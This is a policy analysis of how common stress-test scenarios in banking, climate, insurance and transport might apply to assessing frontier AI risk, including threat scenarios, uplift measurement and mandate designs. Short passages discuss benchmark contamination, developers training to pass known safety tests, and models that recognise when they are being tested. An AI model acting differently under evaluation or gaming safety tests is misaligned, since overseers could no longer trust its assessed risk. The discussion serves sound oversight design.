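Lloyd's adds up the syndicates' losses from each compulsory event. Suppose 40 syndicates would each lose £50 million in the Japanese earthquake. Each could afford this, but the market as a whole would have to pay £2 billion. Lloyd's can't add up losses from the events that syndicates define themselves, because one may have chosen a wildfire and another a dam failure. Those events help find dangers that Lloyd's has overlooked, much as American banks found worse disasters than the Fed's hurricane when they chose their own.

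The results also restrict how much risk a syndicate can take. Lloyd's guidance for 2026 limits the loss from a scenario, before reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), to 80 percent of the syndicate's required capital plus forecast profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30 percent. If capital and profit come to £200 million, the syndicate can lose up to £160 million before reinsurance and £60 million after it. If it expects to lose £90 million after reinsurance in a Florida storm, it has to lower that estimate, either by buying more reinsurance or by insuring fewer buildings there. It could also switch to a more optimistic model of storm damage, which would lower the estimate without making the syndicate safer.

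These limits don't apply to the two events a syndicate chooses itself if it has built its own capital model. This seems sensible, because a limit would penalize a syndicate for choosing a dangerous event. But Lloyd's does apply the limits to the chosen events of syndicates that use its standard model, because it says those events better capture the particular risks of their business. These syndicates therefore have a reason to choose mild events. From 2027, Lloyd's will collect a written description of each syndicate's two events, which should make a mild choice easier to notice.

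Syndicates can also come to depend on the same outside experts. CyberCube, a company that analyses cyber risk, designed three cyber scenarios for the Lloyd's exercise: a power cut, a widespread malware attack and a cloud outage. It also sells software that syndicates can use to calculate their losses in these scenarios. This saves work and probably makes the results more consistent. But if the software underestimates how long businesses take to recover from an outage, every syndicate that relies on it will report too small a loss, and the total that Lloyd's calculates will also be too small.

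Syndicates know the Lloyd's scenarios in advance, so they can prepare for them. In May 2026, Britain's insurance regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, instead released the details of a scenario in stages over three weeks. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents businesses in the market, describes this as a live "fire drill" to see how prepared and responsive firms were. Such an exercise is harder to game, but it mainly tests how people react rather than how much risk their firms have taken on.

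### The US Treasury's yearly attack

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the government shares insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. If the whole industry's losses exceed $200 million, the government pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above a deductible, which is 20 percent of the insurer's yearly premiums in the types of insurance that the programme covers. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $300 million in losses would pay $220 million, and the government would pay $80 million.

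The Treasury collects data from insurers every year to see how well the programme works. Participation was voluntary in 2016, the first year (Insurance Journal, 2016), and became compulsory in 2017. Every data call since then has included a hypothetical attack, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, which writes a new scenario each year.

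Small insurers do not have to estimate their losses from the attack. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), the notice announcing this year's exercise, exempts those with less than $10 million in relevant premiums from the whole data call. Other small insurers, those with less than $1 billion in both premiums and surplus, submit data but skip the questions about the attack.

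In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane and blow it up over a cluster of data centres in Virginia. At the same time, they use malware to shut down a large cloud provider. The form that large insurers fill in, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), fixes many of the facts:

| | What the Treasury fixes | What the insurer works out |
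|---|---|---|
| Buildings | The percentage of damage at each distance from the explosion | Which buildings it insures there and how much it would owe |
| Workers | The percentages killed and injured, and how severe the injuries are | How many of the workers it covers and how much it would owe |
| Cloud services | A quarter return after 18 hours, and the rest in three equal steps over a week | Which customers depend on the provider, how much profit they lose and whether they have backups |
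| Legal questions | The government certifies the attack as terrorism, and exclusions for critical infrastructure do not apply | How much its policies cover |

Insurers report their total loss and divide it into six categories, which show how much policyholders, the insurer, its reinsurers and the government would each bear. They do this separately for cyber policies and for property and workers' compensation.

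Fixing the length of the outage removes one source of disagreement but leaves others. Suppose two insurers have identical customers, who would lose $100 million in total without backups. One insurer assumes that working backups would prevent 20 percent of those losses, and the other assumes 60 percent. They report losses of $80 million and $40 million from the same outage. The legal assumptions also leave out some uncertainty, because after an actual attack, insurers might go to court over whether an exclusion applied.

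Insurers have little opportunity to game this exercise. The Treasury announced the 2026 data call in March 2026, but the imaginary attack takes place in June 2025. Insurers must use the policies they had then, so they can't reduce their exposure after reading the scenario. They also have little reason to try, because a private company collects the answers and passes them on in pooled or anonymous form.

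In the 2026 scenario, insurers projected losses of about $14.6 billion, including nearly $13 billion from cyber policies. The government would pay about $4.8 billion and later recover that amount plus 40 percent through surcharges on commercial insurance. About a third of the projected losses fell on captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. Captives collect only about 5 percent of the relevant premiums, so regulators could not have seen this concentration of risk from premiums alone.

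But the total doesn't estimate the industry's loss from a single attack, because the Treasury told each insurer to assume that the attack hit whichever large cloud provider would cause that insurer the biggest loss. Suppose one insurer would lose $100 million if provider X failed and $20 million if provider Y did, while a second would lose $30 million and $90 million respectively. Adding each insurer's worst case gives $190 million, although a failure of X would cost the two insurers only $130 million and a failure of Y only $110 million. The instruction shows how much each insurer could lose, but the Treasury would have to name one provider for all insurers to estimate the industry's loss from a single attack.

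The results are also little help in tracking how risk changes over time. The 2025 scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, produced losses of about $1.5 billion. Losses were almost ten times as high in 2026 because the Treasury chose a very different attack, even though insurers may not have taken on any more risk. Changing the scenario every year helps people think of more dangers, but measuring whether insurers are becoming safer requires repeating the same one.

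### The proposal for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government set up a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risk. Officials would describe an AI catastrophe in detail, and insurers would estimate the losses.

War games about AI already exist, including some run by the research organization RAND in which people lose control of an AI system. But Carpenter and colleagues point out that these games don't produce systematic estimates of the damage. Insurers employ statisticians and actuaries who estimate losses every day with their company's money at stake. If the government repeated the exercise every year, both it and the insurers would get better at it.

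They also argue that the private sector would not do this as well on its own. The Lloyd's exercises involved 57 underwriting firms in 2023, while more than 700 insurers took part in the Treasury's data call in 2017. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Treasury doesn't require small insurers to estimate losses from the attack. The proposal would be cheap for the government, since the whole terrorism programme costs it $4 million to $7 million a year. That figure excludes the insurers' time, and the Treasury estimates that a large insurer needs about 90 hours to complete the 2026 form, although the attack is only one part of the form.

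### What scenarios add when the estimates are poor

The theory behind the proposal comes from an earlier paper. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. In their process, an agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds the result to its estimate of the total risk, publishes it and writes another story. In simplified form, the total is:

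Expected yearly loss = sum over all known catastrophes of (yearly frequency × average loss)

Suppose people could imagine three catastrophes, each with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year and a loss of $100 billion. Together they add $3 billion to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios, and has a one in three chance of noticing each catastrophe, will count $1 billion of that on average and miss $2 billion. In the model, writing scenarios helps most at the start and helps less if analysts get better at noticing dangers without them.

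The underwriters' loss estimates will be noisy because no real catastrophe has shown what the true loss would be. If the true loss is $100 billion and two underwriters guess $50 billion and $150 billion, their average is still right. In the model, this kind of error makes the estimate of total risk less certain but doesn't change it on average. A scenario with noisy loss estimates can therefore still correct the bigger mistake of leaving a catastrophe out entirely, though the noise reduces the benefit.

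This result depends on the errors averaging out to zero, but in the Bank of England's climate exercise, insurers' estimates probably tended to be too low. If all the underwriters leave out the same kind of damage, adding more underwriters won't correct the average.

The result also covers only errors in the size of the loss, and errors in the frequency can make the estimate worse. Suppose the true values are a 1 percent yearly chance and a $100 billion loss, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A calm underwriter guesses 0.5 percent and $50 billion, and a worried one guesses 1.5 percent and $150 billion. Their guesses average to the true frequency and the true loss, but their expected losses are $0.25 billion and $2.25 billion, which average $1.25 billion. That average is 25 percent too high because the underwriter who overestimated the loss also overestimated the frequency.

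The model can't show that scenarios bring estimates closer to the truth, either. It measures how far the other analyst falls short of the underwriters' estimates, so the underwriters do well partly by definition. *Dark Speculation* argues more convincingly that scenarios help people find ways to prevent a disaster. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The story suggests several points where authorities could step in, such as when the terrorist questions the AI system or looks for a laboratory. People can learn this from the story even if every estimate of the damage is wrong.

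### Estimating the loss is only part of the problem

Like the Bank of England's 2027 test, the Treasury's exercise covers the damage from an attack but not how much a particular AI model raises the chance of one, and insurers have no special knowledge of that. Suppose insurers agree that an attack would cost $10 billion. Developer A's model raises the yearly chance of the attack from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, and developer B's raises it from 1 percent to 3 percent. A's model therefore adds $10 million to the expected yearly loss, and B's adds $200 million. The insurers' estimate can't show this difference because it is the same for both developers.

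A shared loss estimate would still be useful. AI developers know little about what a week without cloud services would cost hospitals or airlines, and a common figure would stop each of them from choosing its own. But it would have to cover more than the Treasury's figure does. The Treasury counts only insured losses, and the 2026 scenario leaves out legal liability and fines. It counts deaths only through workers' compensation claims, so the estimated loss from a pandemic that mostly killed retired people could be fairly low.

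The lack of probabilities also weakens one of the main arguments for the proposal. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. In *Dark Speculation*, underwriters can do this because they estimate how likely each story is and work separately from the people who write it. The Treasury's exercise has the same separation, but insurers estimate only the loss. If the government copied it exactly, an absurd story could produce an enormous loss estimate without anyone estimating the story's probability.

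Adding a question about probability would help, but underwriters would have little evidence for their answers. For cyber attacks, the Federal Insurance Office has instead put data from its yearly collection into a commercial risk model and run 10,000 simulations to estimate how often losses of each size would occur. Such a model still needs assumptions about how often attackers succeed, and a new AI system could make them outdated.

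Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes are very hard to predict and could be much larger than the attacks in the Treasury's scenarios, perhaps global. One disaster could also set off others. They reply first that the damage would often resemble damage insurers already study. A power cut caused by hackers costs a factory the same whether or not they used AI. This argument is convincing for cyber attacks and fairly convincing for biological ones. It is weaker for a chain of disasters, which the model in *Dark Speculation* doesn't cover because it assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely.

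Their second reply is that nobody can know whether the exercise would work until someone tries it. In late 2001, many people thought terrorism was uninsurable, and the United States now has a thriving market for terrorism insurance. But the law requires insurers to offer this cover, and the government has promised to pay most of the cost of a very large attack. Several groups told the Federal Insurance Office that private insurers would not provide enough cover without that promise. The market's growth is therefore weak evidence that insurers can estimate the losses accurately.

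They add that almost any policy for frontier AI would have to grow along with the technology, and that this one is cheap to start. That is a good reason to run a trial. Officials could check whether insurers understood the scenario, whether their estimates roughly agreed and whether anyone learned how to prevent the disaster, but not whether the estimates were right unless something similar happened.

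## How the cases compare and what carries over to frontier AI

The six main cases differ in how much the rule fixed, who did the calculation and what depended on the result.

| Case | What the rule fixed | Who calculated the result | What depended on it | Known in advance? | Comparability | Gaming | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank stress tests | The recession and the calculation | The Fed | Each bank's capital requirement | Scenario predictable, models partly secret | High | Some banks bought hedges to cut projected losses | Business loans became somewhat more alike |
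| Climate stress tests | The scenario, plus the method in the ECB's test | Banks and insurers | No direct effect on capital | Yes | Low, with tenfold differences on the same borrower | No clear sign | Firms planned to leave the same industries |
| Emissions scenarios | Emissions or concentrations of gases | Climate modelling centres | A place in IPCC assessments | Yes | High | No sign | Thousands of studies used an ageing extreme scenario |
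| British transport appraisal | Value of time, wider traffic growth and a central scenario | The project's promoter | Government funding | Yes | Better, but only for the fixed inputs | Possible through the inputs left free | Many forecasts probably shared the same excessive growth |
| Lloyd's disaster scenarios | The events | Each syndicate | Limits on how much risk a syndicate can take | Yes | Enough to add up losses | Possible through a more optimistic model | Possible through shared software |
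| US Treasury's imaginary attack | The attack, the damage rates and the length of the outage | Each insurer | Nothing for the individual insurer | Only after the date of the attack | Partial | Little opportunity | No evidence |

Results became highly comparable in two of the six cases, the Fed's test and climate modelling. In the Fed's test, one body does the calculation for every bank. Climate modelling centres use different models, but researchers want to compare those models, so the remaining differences in results are informative. In the climate stress tests, supervisors wanted to compare the banks' risks, and differences between the banks' models made this harder. AI resembles the climate stress tests in this respect, because a regulator wants to know whose AI model is more dangerous, and differences in how the companies test would make that harder to determine.

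The only clear gaming was in the US bank tests, where billions of dollars depended on the result. People tend to game whatever the rule leaves them free to choose. The Fed controlled the calculation, so banks changed what they held. A British promoter can't change the growth rate, but can still use a high estimate of the minutes a road will save.

Herding depends much less on the stakes than gaming does. No modelling centre lost money by using the wrong emissions scenario, yet thousands of studies relied on RCP8.5. A regulator can probably reduce gaming by attaching fewer consequences to the result, but this would do little about shared errors.

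A mandate for frontier AI might well require each company to test its own product and get a good result before selling it. British transport is the closest case, because the promoter does the calculation and the funding depends on the result. The six cases differ in many ways, so these patterns are only suggestive, and several features of AI could change them.

### Capabilities can change within one scenario cycle

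In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs AI tests, launched a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same conditions eight weeks later. With software adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 99.9 percent in September and its successor, GPT-6.2, scored 100 percent in November.

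A regulator on the Federal Reserve's timetable would have struggled to keep up. The Fed took eight months to get from its draft scenarios for 2026 to the results, even though it called the final scenarios "substantially similar" to the draft. If an AI regulator had started in March 2026 and taken as long, it would have reported results in November from a scenario that assumed AI models could hardly play these games.

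Procedure can add further delay. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented from the Fed's decision to freeze banks' capital buffers until 2027 because the freeze left the buffers at outdated levels. He said the comment process was already making the test stagnate. The same delay would matter more for AI because developers release new models so often. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists four successive versions of OpenAI's main model, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2, between 9 July and 17 November.

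Even specialists find it hard to predict what models will soon be able to do. Before the launch, the designers of ARC-AGI-3 expected AI models to need more moves than people, even in games that the models could solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the adapted software, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In March, an expert could reasonably have written a capability scenario in which AI agents learn new environments by slow trial and error, but that scenario would have been wrong by September.

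An eightfold rise in the ARC-AGI-3 score shows that an assumption about capabilities can go out of date before a regulator finishes using it. The rise doesn't mean that the risk of a cyberattack also rose eightfold, because ARC-AGI-3 is a narrow test, as its designers acknowledge. Its games have fixed rules, whereas a company under attack has staff who respond.

Other parts of a scenario should stay accurate for longer. For example, a week without electricity will cost a hospital about as much next year as it does now. The attacker's assumed budget is less stable than it looks, because $1 million will buy more attempts if AI models become cheaper to run.

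### One test, two very different scores

Astra's two scores also show that a common test doesn't guarantee comparable results. On ARC Prize's standard set-up, every model gets the same simple interface and can carry forward its own notes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These changes raised Astra's score on the same games by 37 percentage points. On the standard set-up, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

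Many people then mistakenly compared scores from different set-ups. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the figures that spread were 99.9 percent for Astra, from the adapted set-up, and 7.8 percent for Sol, from the standard one. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage of the launch. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them.

The standard set-up allows a fairer comparison between companies, but an attacker will use whatever works best. A regulator who prescribed only the standard set-up would have greatly underestimated Astra's ability. The better result also cost less to produce, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so an attacker would not have needed a bigger budget. The size of the error would probably also vary between companies, because a plain interface may suit one company's model better than another's.

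If each company instead uses the set-up in which its own model performs best, the results come closer to what an attacker could achieve. But they also depend on how hard each company tried to find that set-up, and a company that wants a low score has little reason to try hard.

### Training towards a known test

A bank has to buy or sell something to improve its stress test result, but an AI developer can change its result by accident if the test ends up in its model's training data.

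This happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Developers widely used it to report progress, but 18 months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores and urged others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports tests of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, so they must have seen those tasks during training.

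OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. One task required a setting with a particular name, which wasn't given in the problem. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes.

The benchmark also contained mistakes. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that one of its older models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most of the flawed problems had automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, which left almost no room to measure real progress. Three engineers had reviewed every problem before publication, so a regulator should expect some mistakes in its own tests even after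 careful checking.

In this case the leaked answers made models look more capable than they were. A company whose model is being tested for dangerous capabilities would prefer a low score, so deliberate gaming would make the model look less capable. If a regulator published 100 questions that a would-be poisoner might ask, a developer could train its model to refuse all of them and get a perfect result, but the model might still answer a reworded question. This could happen without any dishonesty, since a safety team could easily use the published questions for training simply because they are good examples.

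Knowing the threat scenario helps a developer less than knowing the test questions. If the scenario describes a science graduate with three months to spare, the developer still has to prepare for anything such a person might ask. But the developer also learns which attackers it can ignore without affecting the assessment's result.

A predictable test could also encourage companies to keep smaller safety margins. Banks hold some capital beyond what the Fed requires, and Barr expects them to hold less of this extra capital as the test becomes more routine. Signatories of the EU code choose their own safety margins, so they could respond the same way.

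Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a high-stakes task alone may suggest to a model that it is being tested, because people probably don't yet use models for such tasks.

### Scenarios that could help attackers

Publishing a detailed scenario can be riskier for AI than for insurance. Lloyd's can describe a Florida windstorm in detail without making one more likely. The US Treasury publishes a terrorist attack scenario every year, but it mostly describes the damage, because insurers don't need to know how terrorists would get control of a plane. An AI threat scenario has to cover the steps before the damage, because the assessor wants to know which of them a model makes easier. A list of the points at which amateurs usually fail to make a biological weapon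 would help both testers and amateurs trying to make one.

The risk of publishing a scenario depends on which details it includes. A description of the attacker's education, budget and time reveals almost nothing sensitive. The general stages of a cyberattack are already common knowledge, but disclosing a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed could help real attackers. Biological scenarios are probably the hardest to publish in useful detail.

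Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding errors. A member of the public found a wrong sign in one of the Fed's equations, and outside researchers found the errors in the climate damage estimate used by the NGFS. They could do this only because the material was public. If a regulator blocked a model's release because of a secret scenario, the developer could challenge the decision in court with much the same argument as the banks that sued the Fed.

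A regulator that publishes too much may not be able to repair the damage. Barr complained that the Fed revealed its models before asking the public whether it should. If the Fed regrets this, it can at least write new models, which will make the old ones less useful to banks. But if a scenario reveals a working method for making a weapon, attackers can still use that method after the regulator replaces the scenario.

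### Few developers and no losses to learn from

Bengio and colleagues count only 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A regulator could study the methods of so few companies closely, which the US Treasury can hardly do with hundreds of insurers. Officials could also ask each company about its assumptions and adjust for some of the differences themselves. This weakens the case for standardizing everything.

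The small number of frontier developers would also make it harder to see whether a mandate had done harm. Bräuning and Fillat studied 19 tested banks, which form 171 pairs, and could compare them with large banks outside the test. Five developers form only 10 pairs, and if the mandate covered all of them, there would be no comparable companies outside it. Pooling the results, as the Treasury does to protect insurers, would also conceal less about each company with so few in the pool.

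The lack of past losses is a more serious difference. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI develops quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. A prescribed number could easily become entrenched, because nobody can yet check estimates such as how many groups would use AI to try to start a pandemic.

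When there are no real losses to check estimates against, disagreement between them is one of the few signs that they are unreliable. British banks' estimates for the same borrower differed tenfold, and the Bank of England learned to put little trust in any of them. If it had prescribed the loss rate, the banks would have agreed and the Bank would not have seen how uncertain the estimates were.

The problem should ease sooner for cyberattacks than for biological ones. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI tools in real attacks. A regulator could eventually compare a prescribed number of attempts with the number that security companies observe, although that count would leave out the attempts they miss.

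### Five developers and one overlooked threat

A small calculation shows when a shared blind spot is worse than letting each developer make its own mistakes.

Suppose five developers each have a 0.3 chance of overlooking a particular threat, and a developer that overlooks it neither tests for it nor guards against it. If they write their own scenarios and their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one misses the threat is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. The probability that all five miss it is 0.3^5, or about 0.002.

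Suppose instead that a regulator writes one set of scenarios for everyone and also has a 0.3 chance of overlooking the threat. Either all the developers consider the threat or none of them does, so both probabilities are 0.3. If the developers also write their own scenarios, a developer misses the threat only when the regulator has missed it too, so each probability from the case where developers use only their own scenarios is multiplied by 0.3.

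| | At least one developer misses the threat | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Own scenarios only | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Common scenarios only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Common and own scenarios | 0.25 | 0.0007 |

On average, one and a half developers miss the threat, whether they use only their own scenarios or only the regulator's. With the regulator's common set, however, either all the developers miss it or none do. Whether that is better or worse depends on how the harm comes about.

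One developer's miss can be enough to give an attacker help, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon can try all five models and use one that lacks a safeguard. The chance that such a model exists is 0.83 if each developer uses its own scenarios and 0.30 if all five use a common set. Even if the regulator were much worse than the developers at spotting threats, attackers would find an unguarded model less often with a common set, as long as the regulator overlooked fewer than 83 percent of threats. But whenever it overlooked one, all five models would be unguarded.

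In other cases, one developer's discovery can protect everyone. If one company finds that its model can exploit a common flaw in hospital software, it can tell the software's maker, and the repair will stop attackers who use any of the five models. The harm then happens only if all five developers miss the threat. A common set alone would be far worse than each developer's own scenarios, because the probability that all five miss the threat would be 0.30 instead of 0.002. The common set would do equally well only if the regulator overlooked no more than about 1 threat in 400.

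The discovery helps only if the company passes it on. If a developer that notices a threat warns others only half the time, each developer has a 0.35 chance of both noticing and warning. The chance that none of the five gives a warning is then 0.65^5, or about 0.12. That is still better than 0.30, but much of the advantage of five independent searches is lost.

An attacker who can access only one of the models, chosen more or less at random, falls between these cases. The chance that this model is unguarded is 0.30 if developers use only their own scenarios or only a common set, and 0.09 if they use both.

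The difference also affects how much of the banking experience applies to AI. Bank regulators worry most about many banks failing at once, so they care especially about the chance that all five miss the danger. With some AI threats, a single unguarded model could do nearly as much harm as five, so herding would be a smaller concern than it is in banking.

The calculation assumes that everyone's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely. AI companies read much of the same research, and several could base their scenarios on METR's template. A regulator would probably consult many of the same experts. Suppose that nobody in the field would think of 20 percent of threats, and that the regulator and each developer independently overlook 12.5 percent of the rest. Each still misses 30 percent overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125).

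If each developer writes its own scenarios, the chance that all five miss a threat is then 0.20 instead of 0.002, and the chance that at least one misses it is 0.59 instead of 0.83. With only a common set, both chances are still 0.30. With both kinds of scenarios, the chance that at least one developer misses the threat is 0.25, and the chance that all five do is 0.20. So if developers already think alike, a mandate reduces variety less than the simple calculation suggests. Asking the same companies to write more scenarios would not help much, because the remaining danger comes from threats that none of them would think of.

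The calculation also assumes that developers search as hard as before once they have the regulator's list. Barr doubts that banks would, and a theoretical model by Gandhi and Purnanandam supports him. In the model, a stress test makes a bank care relatively less about risks that only it knows of, and banks are more likely to become similar when the capital requirement is harder to meet.

Suppose a common list makes developers less careful, and each one's chance of missing a threat in its own scenarios rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If mistakes are independent, the regulator and all five developers miss the threat with probability 0.3 × 0.6^5, or about 0.023, roughly ten times the figure without a mandate. The mandate makes it more likely that everyone misses the threat whenever each developer's own chance of a miss rises above about 0.38. But the chance that at least one developer misses the threat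 is still only about 0.30, compared with 0.83 without the mandate. A common list with complacent developers would therefore give an attacker looking for the weakest model fewer openings, but it would also make it much more likely that nobody notices a new danger.

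## Forms a mandate could take

A regulator that wants developers to use common scenarios also has to decide who runs them, who sees the results and what happens to a company that does badly. These choices affect gaming and herding at least as much as the wording of the scenarios does.

### A specimen scenario

The invented scenario below concerns a cyberattack and leaves out anything that would help someone carry one out.

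| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Two people with computer science degrees who want money and have never worked as hackers |
| Resources | Four weeks of full-time work, $20,000 and no inside help |
| Model access | An ordinary paid account, or a copy of the model if the developer lets anyone download it |
| Safeguards assumed | One result with the developer's normal safeguards and one with them switched off |
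| Class of target | A hospital group with 1,000 to 5,000 staff and average security, represented by a replica network |
| Outcome measured | The percentage of pairs who make the replica's patient records unavailable for 24 hours |
| Comparison without the model | Similar pairs with no AI, and similar pairs with the best model that is free to download |
| Date of assumed capability | 1 July 2027 |

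*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) already offers a template for arguing, from evidence and explicit claims, that a model's cyber risk is acceptable. The template organizes the argument, whereas a mandated scenario would also fix the attacker and the target. The scenario wouldn't specify how many such pairs exist, so a regulator who wanted a figure for expected harm would have to prescribe the number of pairs separately.

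The form includes two results, one with safeguards on and one with them off, because how well a safeguard works can depend on how the developer releases the model and who is attacking, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Suppose 6 percent of pairs succeed with the safeguards on and 30 percent with them off. If someone finds a way around the safeguards, the risk rises from the 6 percent figure towards the 30 percent figure. Only the 30 percent figure matters if people can download the model and remove its safeguards.

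The scenario's date can change how much uplift a developer reports. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. (People can use a closed model only through a service that the developer controls.) If this gap persists, downloadable models in July 2027 will match closed models from December 2026 to March 2027. A developer that releases a model in January 2027 could then report almost no uplift under this scenario, because criminals will be able to get similar help for free by July. If the scenario were dated 1 January instead, downloadable models would match closed models from the previous June to September, and the same new model would show more uplift.

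The pairs with no AI show the total effect of AI. If 5 percent of them succeed, compared with 20 percent of those using a free model and 30 percent of those using the new one, the new model has added 10 percentage points to what criminals could already do, and AI as a whole has added 25.

Measuring such differences with human volunteers is expensive. With 40 pairs in each group, a difference between 8 successes with the free model and 12 with the new one could easily be due to chance. To reliably distinguish a 20 percent success rate from a 30 percent one, testers would need roughly 300 pairs in each group. At $2,000 per person per week, one group would cost $4.8 million in wages.

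Each developer would need four groups: no AI, the free model, and the new model with and without safeguards. Five developers working separately would pay for 20 groups, or $96 million. Under a common scenario, a regulator could run the no-AI and free-model groups once and share the results, reducing the total to 12 groups and about $58 million. In practice, developers would probably use automated tests and much smaller trials, but they could still share these comparison groups. Sharing would also stop a developer from making its model look harmless by recruiting unusually skilled people for the comparison.

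Regulators could use this scenario in at least five ways:

| Design | Who writes and updates the scenarios | What becomes public | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary library | Government institutes and companies | The scenarios, plus any results that companies choose to release | A small staff |
| Compulsory reports with no consequence | The regulator | The scenarios and a summary of the results | Developers' testing |
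| Compulsory common set plus own scenarios | The regulator writes the common set, and each developer writes its own | The common scenarios and results, with outlines of the developers' own | More testing, and officials to review it |
| Undisclosed or rotating scenarios | Government evaluators | General descriptions beforehand, results and retired scenarios afterwards | Expert staff and secure facilities |
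| Release depends on the result | The regulator, probably after public comment | Possibly most of the test | Testing, delays and lawsuits |

### A voluntary library

AISI's plans are closest to the voluntary library. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI wants to develop best practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards. That best practice could include common scenarios, but the paper doesn't commit AISI to writing any.

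A library could also be international. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, which completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. If these institutes maintained a library, a developer could run one set of scenarios for all of them.

A library of scenarios is cheap, and it carries little risk of herding because developers can ignore a bad scenario. But it does little to make assessments comparable. If two companies each pick three of ten scenarios at random, there is a 29 percent chance they will share none. Companies would not actually pick at random, and one might well choose the scenarios in which its model looks safest.

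American opinion is divided on voluntary rules in general. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls a voluntary agreement between the White House and some leading AI companies in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other campaign groups had already argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The letter does not mention common scenarios.

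### Compulsory reports with no consequence

A regulator could require every developer to run the hospital scenario and report the result, but promise not to block a release because of it. This would give the regulator comparable results from all developers, including those that would rather not take part. Developers would have little reason to game the test if the results stayed confidential, and somewhat more if customers and journalists could read them.

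Such a duty would fit fairly well with California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on that law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, supports letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. One benefit of SB 53, according to the report, is that it produces evidence for later policy. The report's summary does not mention common scenarios, but a company could keep its own methods and add one comparable result, which would give California more evidence with little loss of flexibility.

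If a mandate required only reporting, a developer could report a terrible result and release the model anyway. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of British MPs, raises a similar worry about Britain's current system, in which companies cooperate with AISI voluntarily and nothing guarantees that they will act when its assessment differs from their own. Compulsory reports would give officials better evidence in such a disagreement, but no power to overrule the company.

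### A common set plus each developer's own scenarios

Lloyd's already combines compulsory scenarios with ones that each syndicate writes. An AI regulator might write six common scenarios and ask each developer to write two more about the dangers the developer considers most serious for its own model. If several developers described the same new danger, the regulator could add it to the common set.

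Caputo and colleagues suggest how the common set might vary by risk. They favour numerical estimates for cyberattacks, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and existing incident-reporting systems will record many of them. A regulator could therefore check its numbers against real attacks. For some other risks, where numerical estimates would be too uncertain to be useful, they propose a "core set of representative scenarios". A model that could cause the whole harm would go in the highest risk tier, and one that could cause part of it would go in a lower tier. They admit that nobody can map every possible harm from a general-purpose model, and they want to leave room for companies to try different methods.

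This design reduces herding more than a common set alone if developers take their own scenarios seriously. The regulator should not set a pass mark for those scenarios, because developers would then have reason to invent mild ones. It could instead ask developers to explain each choice in writing, and question any developer that missed a danger its competitors had noticed. Officials would also need to keep some of these scenarios confidential, since a developer's scenario about biological weapons might help an attacker.

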